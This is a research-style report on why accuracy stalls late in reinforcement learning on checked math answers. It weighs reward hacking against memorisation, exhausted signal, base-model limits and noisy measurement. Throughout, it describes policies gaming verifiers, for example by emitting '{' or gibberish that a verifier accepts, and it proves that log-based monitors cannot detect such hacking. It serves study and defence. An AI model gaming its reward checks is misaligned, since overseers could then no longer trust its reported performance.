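# Diagnosing late-training plateaus in reinforcement learning on verifiable math rewards: reward hacking or capability limits

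## How models are trained on checked math answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an attempt, the program accepts or rejects it, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The name comes from Lambert and colleagues' *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. Earlier recipes trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and used its scores as the reward. RLVR replaces that second model with a checking function. Math suits the method because a competition problem usually has one final answer, and comparing it with the model's answer takes little compute.

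Late in such training, accuracy on held-out problems (those not used in training) often stops rising, sometimes while the reward keeps increasing. The model may have learned to produce answers that the checker wrongly accepts. It may also have learned all it can from the training problems, or be near the limit of what training can draw from the base model (the model before this training). Or accuracy may still be improving, but the measurement is too noisy to show it. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of what happens in a single training step.

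### One training step

Suppose a training problem is "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", with the reference answer 24. The model being trained is called the policy because the algorithm treats it as a probability distribution over responses. The training program samples several responses to this problem, called rollouts. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ. Some reach 24, one omits a prime factor and gets 12, and another hits the length limit before reaching an answer.

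An extraction step then looks for the final answer in each text. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report on the reasoning model that popularised this kind of training, describes requiring the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that simple rules could find it. When Lambert and colleagues scored models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, replacing a single extraction pattern with three alternatives sometimes changed the reported scores by up to 10 points, with no change to the models.

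The verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects a response, then compares the extracted answer with the reference and returns a reward of 1 or 0. In this basic setup the reasoning has no effect on the reward, so a rollout that guesses 24 gets the same reward as one that derives it.

The last part is the update. A common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a separate model to estimate how well the policy should do on a problem. GRPO uses the average of the group instead, and gives each rollout an "advantage":

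A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the verifier accepts two of eight rollouts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The update raises the probability of the tokens (words and word pieces) in accepted rollouts and lowers it for those in rejected ones, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces a bad step in an accepted solution as much as the good steps.

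Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, wrote the advantages in closed form. If the verifier accepts a share p of the responses to a problem, an accepted response gets √((1−p)/p) and a rejected one gets −√(p/(1−p)). With one accepted rollout in eight, that one gets +2.65. With seven accepted in eight, each gets only +0.38. Rare successes therefore carry a lot of weight, which is sensible when the success is real. The formula is the same when it isn't. A wrong answer that slips past the verifier on a hard problem, where all seven other rollouts fail, gets the largest push available to a group of that size. (If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.)

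Two mechanisms usually limit the update. Clipping caps how much credit the algorithm gives for changing a response's probability in one go. The other is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from a reference model's. For an idealised GRPO with this penalty, Mroueh proved that, under mild assumptions, the probability of success settles above the reference model's, where success means only that a response receives a reward of 1. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) infer from this result that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including its mistakes.

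For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses in total. If one response in ten thousand triggered a verifier fault, the fault would occur about 500 times in a run of that size, even before any learning made it more common.

### Three kinds of math verifier

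Rule-based verifiers match answers using hand-written rules. The simplest compare strings, and better ones parse the mathematical notation and test whether two expressions are equal. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of equivalent answers that these verifiers can fail to match, such as 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Rule-based math verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers (false negatives) rather than accepting wrong ones (false positives).

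Model-based verifiers are language models that judge whether an answer matches the reference, sometimes using the question as well. They handle unusual formats better than rules do, but they take more compute to run, and some can approve text that contains no answer. A generative verifier writes reasoning before its verdict, while a discriminative one outputs the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues also built a hybrid in which the model checks only the answers that the rules reject.

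*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training runs with rule-based and model-based verifiers. The choice of verifier made little difference on a dataset whose answers are numbers and simple expressions, but a large difference on one whose answers are complex mathematical objects. DeepSeek-AI used no neural reward models in its reasoning training because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large runs.

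With formal proof checkers, the response has to include a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small trusted program checks that each step follows. This is about as reliable as checking gets, but Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean only certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check whether that statement means the same as the original problem, so a valid proof can be worthless if the problem was translated badly.

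### Training reward, probe accuracy and true accuracy

Discussions of a stalled run often slide between three quantities.

Training reward is the share of rollouts that the training verifier accepts, but the curve in a training log may include other rewards. DeepSeek-AI, for example, gave its reward for correct formatting the same weight as its reward for a correct answer, so the total could rise because the model had learned to use the right tags. Anyone diagnosing a run should plot the accuracy reward alone.

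True accuracy is the share of responses that are correct, whether or not the verifier accepts them. Suppose it is 60%, and the verifier rejects 10% of the correct responses and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The training reward is 54% + 2% = 56%. If the policy then learns to phrase its wrong answers so that the verifier accepts half of them, the reward rises to 54% + 20% = 74%, while true accuracy stays at 60%.

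Researchers can't observe true accuracy directly at this scale, so they estimate it with a strong checker, a judge that is independent of the training verifier, more reliable and usually more expensive. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training problems, generated responses and had the language model GPT-4o mark them. They also compared GPT-4o's marks with those of human annotators on 1,000 examples and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

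Probe accuracy is the score on a probe set, a fixed collection of held-out problems that researchers run at successive checkpoints. If the training verifier also marks the probe set, an exploit that works in training can work there too, and training reward and probe accuracy can rise together on wrong answers. A strong checker removes most of that risk. Gupta and Joshi therefore want papers to report the evaluation grader separately from the training verifier. Sampling settings also affect the score. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-scored a published 1.5-billion-parameter model under standardised conditions. The model's score fell from 48.1% to 45.6% on AIME 2024, a US high-school competition, and rose from 79.3% to 85.7% on AMC 2023, another competition.

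A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. It might flag responses whose activations look like those of reward hacking, but it doesn't produce an accuracy score. Despite the similar name, linear probes are unrelated to probe sets.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the training reward in ways that do not serve the intended task, which in math is solving the problem. A policy is hacking if it earns reward by outputting a string that the verifier accepts without solving the problem, or by exploiting a bug in answer matching. This requires no intention, because the training update reinforces whatever earned the reward.

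Over-optimisation is about the result and leaves the means open: training on a proxy reward has gone past the point where the true objective stops improving or falls. The standard reference is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgement is expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for it and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and then optimised policies against the proxies. Gold reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

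R = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The curve is back at its starting value at d = e^(α/β), so the peak comes about 37% of the way there. The authors warn that the formula probably fails very close to the start. Their proxies were also learned preference models, so none of this gives a number for a rule-based math verifier.

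Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe over-optimisation as a regime where true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases, although they also write that performance can "plateau or degrade" past a certain budget. A flat accuracy curve would not count as over-optimisation under the strict definition. This report uses the broader definition because it is more useful for diagnosing plateaus.

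A gap between proxy and true reward can also open without any exploit. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, optimisation partly selects outputs whose noise happens to be high. Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly simple assumptions about the distributions, the true reward still rises, but by less than the proxy. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of hacking when both rewards are rising.

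Models trained with RLVR can still be over-optimised. Lambert and colleagues saw average benchmark scores drop significantly as the policy moved further from its starting model, though an average over many skills can fall for reasons unrelated to the math verifier.

### Four pictures of reward and accuracy

Plot training reward and accuracy against training steps, and the late part of the run will look roughly like one of four pictures.

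Training is healthy when training reward and held-out accuracy both rise, provided the accuracy comes from a trustworthy scorer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over its training run. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that models which generalise well go through a long phase in which training reward and held-out performance rise together.

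Rising reward with flat accuracy can result from reward hacking, but memorisation produces much the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi include a case of hacking from Helff and colleagues, on logic puzzles, where the checker tested only the predicted labels and the trained models listed labels instead of working out the rule. True reward stalled from about step 250 while the checker's reward kept rising. Rahman and colleagues found memorisation when they trained Llama models on as few as eight problems. The models quickly reached perfect training reward, with limited gains on held-out problems. The verifier was working correctly, since the answers it accepted matched the references. Running a strong checker on the training problems would separate the two cases, because it would reject the label lists that the puzzle verifier accepted but would accept the memorised answers.

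Training reward can rise while accuracy falls. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with one fine-tuned generative verifier, the reward surged at around iteration 450 and diverged from GPT-4o's scores, which later dropped steeply. The model had started to output single characters such as "{" or long runs of gibberish, and the verifier accepted them. Both curves came from training problems, so a failure to generalise cannot explain the gap. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar pattern outside math, where the reward from a helpfulness model rose as scores on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

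When both curves are flat, the reward may be near its maximum. Rahman and colleagues call training saturated once the reward first reaches 99% of its maximum for the run. One math-specialised Qwen model, trained on eight problems, gained 29.7 points on a 500-problem subset of MATH before that step and at most 1.5 points after it. The reward can also be stuck near its minimum. In the same study, the smaller models solved none of the graph problems in 16 attempts each, which left no correct answers to reinforce, so the researchers used larger models for those tasks.

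Gupta and Joshi use "plateau" only when true reward stalls while the proxy rises, and call it "divergence" when true reward falls. In this report, a plateau is any stretch of training in which probe accuracy does not rise by more than measurement error, regardless of how the reward changes.

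## What could make accuracy stop rising, and what each cause predicts

Probe accuracy can stop rising for at least five reasons: reward hacking, an exhausted training signal, memorised training problems, the limit of the base model, and faulty measurement. Several of these produce the same curves in a training log, so telling them apart requires other measurements.

### The five causes

When a policy is reward hacking, it learns to produce accepted errors, which are wrong responses that the verifier accepts. The hacked share, meaning the fraction of accepted responses that are accepted errors, then grows. Some of the most direct evidence of such growth comes from outside math. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended medical and science questions. A language model awarded credit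 for each item on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated what fraction a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, that fraction rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, while the panel's own scores levelled off. (GPT-4o-mini is also the model that Huang and colleagues used as a strong checker for math answers. Whether a checker counts as strong depends on the task.)

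Accuracy can also stop rising because the training signal runs out. A group of rollouts that all get the same reward gives GRPO no learning signal. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes training stalling for this reason on problems that the policy almost always solves. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, all rollouts succeed in about 66% of groups of eight (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Problems that the policy never solves also produce groups with identical rewards. A verifier that rejects correct answers can do the same, and Gupta and Joshi report that false negatives spanning a whole domain produced a plateau in one controlled study.

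Memorisation is harder to recognise, because the reward keeps rising. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on the MATH training set. For five epochs, success on the training problems rose together with accuracy on MATH-500, a held-out set. After that, training success climbed from 68.69% to 77.06% while MATH-500 accuracy stayed at around 72%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. Standard GRPO earned much more training reward than a variant that periodically reduces the weight updates to a single component, but it had no matching advantage on test problems.

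Accuracy can also stay flat while the set of problems a policy can solve keeps changing. *RLoop* (2025) tracked which validation problems a policy could solve at each checkpoint. The policy kept learning to solve new problems throughout training, but it also forgot how to solve others, and eventually it forgot them as fast as it learned new ones.

The base-model limit rests on the idea that RLVR mostly sharpens, meaning it raises the probability of answers the base model could already reach and does not add new ones. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) analyses an idealised update that shifts probability toward correct responses but leaves a response at zero if the base model gave it zero probability. Real language models give every string some probability, so the practical limit comes from sampling. A solution that the base model produces once in a billion attempts is unlikely to appear in a run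 with five million rollouts.

The usual test for whether training only makes the base model's existing correct answers more likely is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. If so, pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k never exceeds the base model's. In Chen and colleagues' run, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yue and colleagues (2025) had interpreted such declines as evidence that RLVR does not extend the base model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues argue instead that a problem the policy solves one time in eight already has a pass@256 of practically 1, so more training on it cannot raise that figure and may lower the figure on other problems. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on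 difficult benchmarks. This result weakens the case for treating a falling pass@k as evidence of a base-model limit.

The remaining cause is faulty measurement. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on small-budget training runs, mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. If a policy solves 72% of problems, accuracy measured from one attempt at each of 36 problems has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. With 500 problems, the standard error is about 2 points, which is still enough to hide a slow improvement.

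### The predictions side by side

Each cause, acting alone, predicts a different combination of measurements. Accuracy and pass@k here are as a strong checker would score them.

| Cause | Training reward | Independently scored accuracy | Hacked share | pass@k at large k | Response to a better verifier in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Rises | Flat or falling, on training and held-out problems alike | Rises | Often falls, as the exploit displaces real attempts | Reward drops at once; accuracy may start rising again |
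| Exhausted signal | Flat, near its maximum or near zero | Flat | Low and steady | Roughly flat | Little change, unless the old verifier was rejecting correct answers |
| Memorised problems | Rises | Rises on training problems, flat on held-out ones | Low and steady | Flat or falling | Little change |
| Base-model limit | Levels off, often below its maximum | Flat | Low and steady | No higher than the base model's | Little change |
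| Faulty measurement | Any shape | Rising, once the sample is large enough and the scoring sound | Low and steady | Any shape | Little change; better evaluation removes the plateau |

The hacked share and the response to a better verifier are the most useful columns for identifying hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the response to a better verifier by repeating their runs with a stronger training verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, and otherwise the same settings. Training reward and the panel's score now rose together. In medicine, the fraction of new credit that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier improved until the end. Because these were separate runs from the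 start, they are good evidence that a better verifier can prevent this kind of plateau, but they are less informative about whether switching verifiers midway would help a policy that has already learned to hack.

Real runs can match several rows at once, so finding one cause does not rule out the others, and a hacked share above zero does not by itself explain a plateau. In Chen and colleagues' run, the share of training weight on problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so the signal was running out in the same epochs that the policy was overfitting and pass@256 was falling.

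### What counts as correct

The hacked share depends on what the reward is meant to reflect, which Gupta and Joshi say the designer has to choose. Usually the reward is meant to reflect a correct final answer. If it is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive.

Suppose the verifier accepts 100 responses to the problem about the divisors of 360, all with the final answer 24. Eighty derive it properly, while the other twenty guess it or make two mistakes that cancel. The hacked share is zero if only the final answer counts and 20% if the reasoning must be valid, even though the policy and the training log are the same in both cases.

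Under the final-answer standard, exact matching leaves little room for hacking. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a precision of 0.99 or higher for rule-based math checkers, so at most 1% of the responses they accept are wrong. That figure comes from fixed collections of responses, so the hacked share may start low but grow if a policy in training finds checker errors that those collections don't contain. The survey notes that the paper on PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, calls exact match unhackable. That is close to true of final answers but false of reasoning, which exact matching ignores. Researchers have found shortcuts behind correct final answers, so the second standard matters in practice.

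Anyone judging whether a run is hacking should therefore first define what counts as hacking. Two people who disagree about a run may have the same measurements and disagree only about whether the twenty lucky answers count.

### The 2022 over-optimisation law

The best-known quantitative account of proxy rewards going wrong is older than RLVR. It is the 2022 law of Gao and colleagues, R = d (α − β log d), which relates true reward to d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. That curve describes reinforcement learning. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and there they fitted

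R = d (α − β d)

This curve peaks at d = α/(2β), halfway to the point where all the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions in an experiment up to n = 60,000. True reward improved with more preference data and with larger proxies, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to get the same effect, so Gao and colleagues warn against using distance to compare methods.

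The law has held up reasonably well for preference-based rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm may not be essential. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons in the dataset and K is the KL budget. When data is the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by a factor of only √2.

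The picture changes with a verifier that returns 0 or 1. A reward model can always prefer one response to another, so optimisation keeps moving toward extreme scores, where the proxy may be least reliable. With a binary verifier there are no extreme scores to chase. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out the consequence for best-of-n. Draw N responses from a fixed model and submit a random one from those that the verifier accepts. If each response has probability s of being accepted and probability a of being both accepted and correct, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

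(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The success rate never falls as N grows, even though the verifier makes mistakes. It levels off at a/s, the verifier's precision. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct response and 5% of wrong ones. Then a = 0.30 and s = 0.335, and success rises from 30% with one sample to 72% with four and 89% with sixteen, close to the ceiling of 89.6%.

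Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that every policy whose responses all pass the verifier earns the same expected reward, whether it repeats one accepted string or spreads its probability over all of them. The reward therefore does not favor correct responses over wrong ones that the verifier accepts, or the reverse. Adding a KL penalty breaks the tie, because the ideal optimum then keeps the base model's relative probabilities among accepted responses. This implies that, on each problem, the share of accepted responses that are wrong would stay the same as in the base model, and accuracy would rise with the acceptance rate.

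Real policies cannot represent that optimum exactly. Dymetman argues, and illustrates with a toy experiment, that in that case weakening the penalty drives the policy toward a handful of accepted outputs. The policy loses variety if those outputs are correct solutions, and accuracy if they are accepted errors. Distance from the starting model doesn't determine which happens, so the hacked share is the quantity to follow.

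### Acceptance rate and hacked share

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built their analysis around it. They assume for simplicity that the verifier has no false negatives, which leaves three kinds of response: correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. Let p be the acceptance rate, which is also the training reward, and q the hacked share. Then

true accuracy = p(1 − q)

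Suppose a run starts its late phase with p = 0.60 and q = 0.05. By the end the reward has risen to 0.80. Whether the policy is any better depends on q:

| p | q | Accepted errors, pq | True accuracy, p(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.2875 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

If the hacked share q rises to 0.2875, accuracy does not change, because reward and accepted errors both rise by 20 points. If q rises only to 0.20, the hacked share has quadrupled, but accuracy still improves by 7 points. A growing hacked share is therefore not enough to show that hacking caused a plateau, since the share must have grown enough to offset the rise in reward.

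How much is enough follows from differentiating p(1 − q). Write p′ and q′ for the rates at which p and q change. Accuracy changes at the rate (1 − q)p′ − pq′, so it falls exactly when

p q′ > (1 − q) p′

The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted responses shift toward errors, and the right side is the accuracy gained from wider acceptance. At p = 0.60 and q = 0.05, the hacked share has to rise by about 1.58 points (0.95/0.60) for each point that reward rises to cancel the gain. At p = 0.80 and q = 0.2875, it has to rise by only 0.89 points, so when hacking is already worse, a smaller further increase can turn a plateau into a decline.

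Moya and colleagues prove that this inequality is necessary and sufficient for reward hacking in a strict sense. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, a later policy has higher reward and lower accuracy than an earlier one if and only if the inequality holds at some moment between them.

### What makes the hacked share grow

They also derive the rate at which the hacked share changes. For each kind of response, let s be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise the log-probability of that kind fastest. Call these directions s_G for correct responses, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected ones. The log-odds of the hacked share, log(q/(1 − q)), then change at the rate

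p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

The hacked share grows when the sum in brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias, and it is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the update reinforces them more as that share grows.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when the change that separates correct responses from rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct responses. For example, suppose a response counts as correct only if its reasoning is valid, and most rejected rollouts hit the length limit before answering. Training then pushes the policy to answer sooner, which may help guesses even more than derivations. If correct responses instead differ from rejected ones in how careful their algebra is, leakage is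 probably negative and works against the hacking.

One example shows how much this term matters. Suppose a single problem has three possible responses, one of each kind, and each response has its own adjustable parameter. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, where q is the hacked share, so the share grows only if it is already above one half. A share of 5% would shrink, so it could not rise to 28.75% in this model. Such a rise requires a policy in which reinforcing correct responses also makes accepted errors more likely. A neural network can easily be such a policy because all its responses share the same parameters. A low hacked share early in training is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that the share will stay low.

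The experiments show the same dependence on the starting point. In a simplified one-step decision problem, reward and accuracy both improved when the hacked share started at 0.1. When it started at 0.3, accuracy rose and then fell, and when it started at 0.5, accuracy fell throughout.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, a hacked share of about 98%. The researchers had deliberately taught the model the exploit beforehand, using equal numbers of exploit examples and correct responses. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO can amplify an available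 exploit until nearly all responses use it, but it provides little evidence about how often a math policy would find one.

### Why the training log cannot settle the question

The value of q distinguishes hacking from the other causes, but Moya and colleagues prove that it cannot, in general, be determined from the training log. This holds even if the log contains every prompt, response and verdict, the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything computed from them.

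The proof compares two imaginary worlds with the same verifier, starting policy and random seeds. The only difference is that every accepted response is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. At the first step, both runs sample the same responses, receive the same rewards and make the same update. They therefore start the second step from the same policy, and every later step matches in the same way. Because the updates don't depend on whether accepted responses are correct, the two logs are identical. Any alarm computed from the log goes off in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

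Knowing that accepted errors exist doesn't help. Suppose a world contains both correct responses and accepted errors, and a second world is identical except that every accepted response that was correct is now an error, and vice versa. The log is again the same in both worlds. A monitor's verdict on each accepted response is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its chance of error on that response is at least one half in at least one of them.

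The same swap shows that no fix is guaranteed to work, because an update that makes accepted errors rarer in one world makes correct responses rarer in the other. This also applies to KL penalties. They keep the rate of accepted errors within √(K/2) of the reference model's, where K is the KL divergence (10 percentage points for K = 0.02), but don't determine whether it rises or falls.

The impossibility result still holds when the verifier has false negatives. Moya and colleagues note that allowing them only adds more possible worlds, and the indistinguishable pairs are still among them. The formula for true accuracy does change, to p(1 − q) plus the share of responses that are correct but rejected. In the earlier example, true accuracy is 60% and the reward is 56% because the verifier rejects correct responses amounting to 6% of the total and accepts wrong ones amounting to 2%. If the policy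 learns the notation that the verifier expects, the reward rises to 62% while independently scored accuracy stays at 60%, and the hacked share falls slightly. With a rule-based verifier, this harmless explanation should be checked before concluding that the policy is hacking.

The assumption of no prior knowledge is much stronger. The proofs allow any labelling of the accepted responses, including one in which "{" is a correct answer to a question about divisors. The verifier in Huang and colleagues' hacked run accepted exactly that answer, and anyone who read the rollouts would immediately dismiss the idea that it was correct. Moya and colleagues accept that knowledge of the task can exclude the alternatives on which the proofs depend. Reading rollouts can therefore work very well, but it relies on the reader's knowledge of math and works least well on accepted errors that resemble good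 solutions. Warning signs such as sudden changes in response length are likewise only as good as someone's prior idea of what hacking looks like.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the policy's own probabilities that closely tracked their panel's scores without using correctness labels (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each of four runs). They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely those responses were without the rubric. In every run, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. This result is compatible with the proofs, which only exclude a method that is guaranteed to work whatever the truth about correctness. The signal is useful only if the rubric, and the model's ability to use it, are informative about quality. They also needed the panel to check that the signal worked, and a math problem with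 a single reference answer has no rubric to put in the prompt.

A probe set scored by a strong checker gets around the proofs more directly, because the checker's verdicts depend on correctness and would differ between the two worlds. This can take little outside information. In a random sample of 50 accepted responses, a hacked share of 5% would produce two or three errors on average, and a share of 28.75% would produce about fourteen. Moya and colleagues also use such labels to correct the training itself. The checker must be independent of the verifier, since a checker that misses the same kinds of errors will approve the same wrong responses.

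The proof also applies to a probe set scored by the training verifier, because it covers any further queries to that verifier, on new problems as well as old ones. Such a probe set can still help reveal memorisation, because its problems are new to the policy. But in the worked case, an exploit that works equally well on held-out problems would raise the probe score from 60% to 80%, and no plateau would appear. So if the training reward climbs while the probe score stays flat, an exploit that works on any problem is unlikely, and memorisation or an exploit tied to particular training problems is a better explanation.

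## Checking that the plateau is real

Faulty measurement is the easiest cause to check, because the check needs only saved checkpoints and some re-scoring. The learning-rate schedule is worth checking at the same time, since it can stop progress in a policy that could still improve.

### Sampling error

Suppose a policy solves a share p of all problems of some kind, and a probe set contains N of them. With one attempt per problem, the score has a standard error of

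√(p(1 − p)/N)

which is roughly how far the score typically lands from p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the statistical background. With 30 problems, the size of an AIME set, and p = 50%, the standard error is about 9.1 points. With 500 problems and p = 80%, it is about 1.8. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the first score is good to ±18 points and the second to ±3.5.

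Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, scored nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed for sampling. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and the 40 of AMC 2023. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on test sets this small.

Averaging removes only part of the error, though. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a score into prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, and data noise, which depends on which questions happen to be in the set. Suppose the policy solves half of a 30-problem set 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The standard error is 9.1 points with one attempt per problem and 7.4 with 32. Even unlimited attempts would leave it at 7.3, because another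 30 problems might have included more easy ones.

Data noise is easy to overlook because it doesn't make the curve fluctuate. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) scored checkpoints on AIME 2024 using 32 answers per problem under each of three sampling seeds, and the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.7 to 1.2 points. In the example above, repeat scores would vary by about 1.0 point, but the average would be uncertain by 7.4 points as an estimate of accuracy on similar problems.

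A small evaluation set can also create an apparent plateau if one checkpoint gets a lucky score. When Verma enlarged the evaluation from 36 questions to 500, a search agent's trivia score at step 750 fell from 66.7% to 55.6%. If later checkpoints had been compared with the first score, they could have improved by ten points and still looked worse.

### Comparing checkpoints problem by problem

If we treat the scores of two checkpoints as independent, the standard error of their difference is about √2 times that of either score. But both checkpoints usually attempt the same problems, and a problem that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison averages the score differences on each problem, so the shared difficulty cancels out.

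For example, suppose an early checkpoint solves 400 of 500 problems and a later one solves 416, having gained 26 and lost 10. The improvement is 3.2 points. Treated as independent, the two scores give a standard error of 2.4 points, and the improvement could easily be chance. The paired standard error uses the 36 problems that changed:

√((36/500 − 0.032²)/500) ≈ 1.2 points

In the paired analysis, the improvement is 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The unpaired analysis uses the same curve but doesn't show that it is probably still rising.

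Extra attempts per problem help much more once the comparison is paired. The remaining data noise comes from some problems improving more than others, and it is usually small between similar models. Wang calculated the effect for models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem can detect a difference of about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over several attempts lowers this to 8, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

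Neighbouring checkpoints can supply some of the extra attempts. When Wang compared two training runs on software repair, averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. The same method works within a single run if the average of five checkpoints from the start of the suspected plateau is compared with the average of five from the end.

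### Repeating the training run

Careful scoring can show that one run has stopped improving, but it takes several runs with different seeds to show that the training recipe reliably stops there. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, which set the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. The spread between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of the 1,000-item test. By contrast, three runs of the method in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* differed by only about 0.3 points, so each setup needs its own measurement of the spread.

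Verma uses a standard formula for the number of runs that each of two recipes needs:

n ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect with 80% probability at the 5% significance level. With σ at 5 points, as in Verma's runs, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per recipe, a 3-point difference takes 44 and a 2-point difference takes 99. Few groups can do that many runs. Tu and colleagues ask for at least three seeds with 95% intervals, which is enough to see whether the flattening recurs but not to detect a 2-point difference between recipes.

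### Gains and losses behind a flat average

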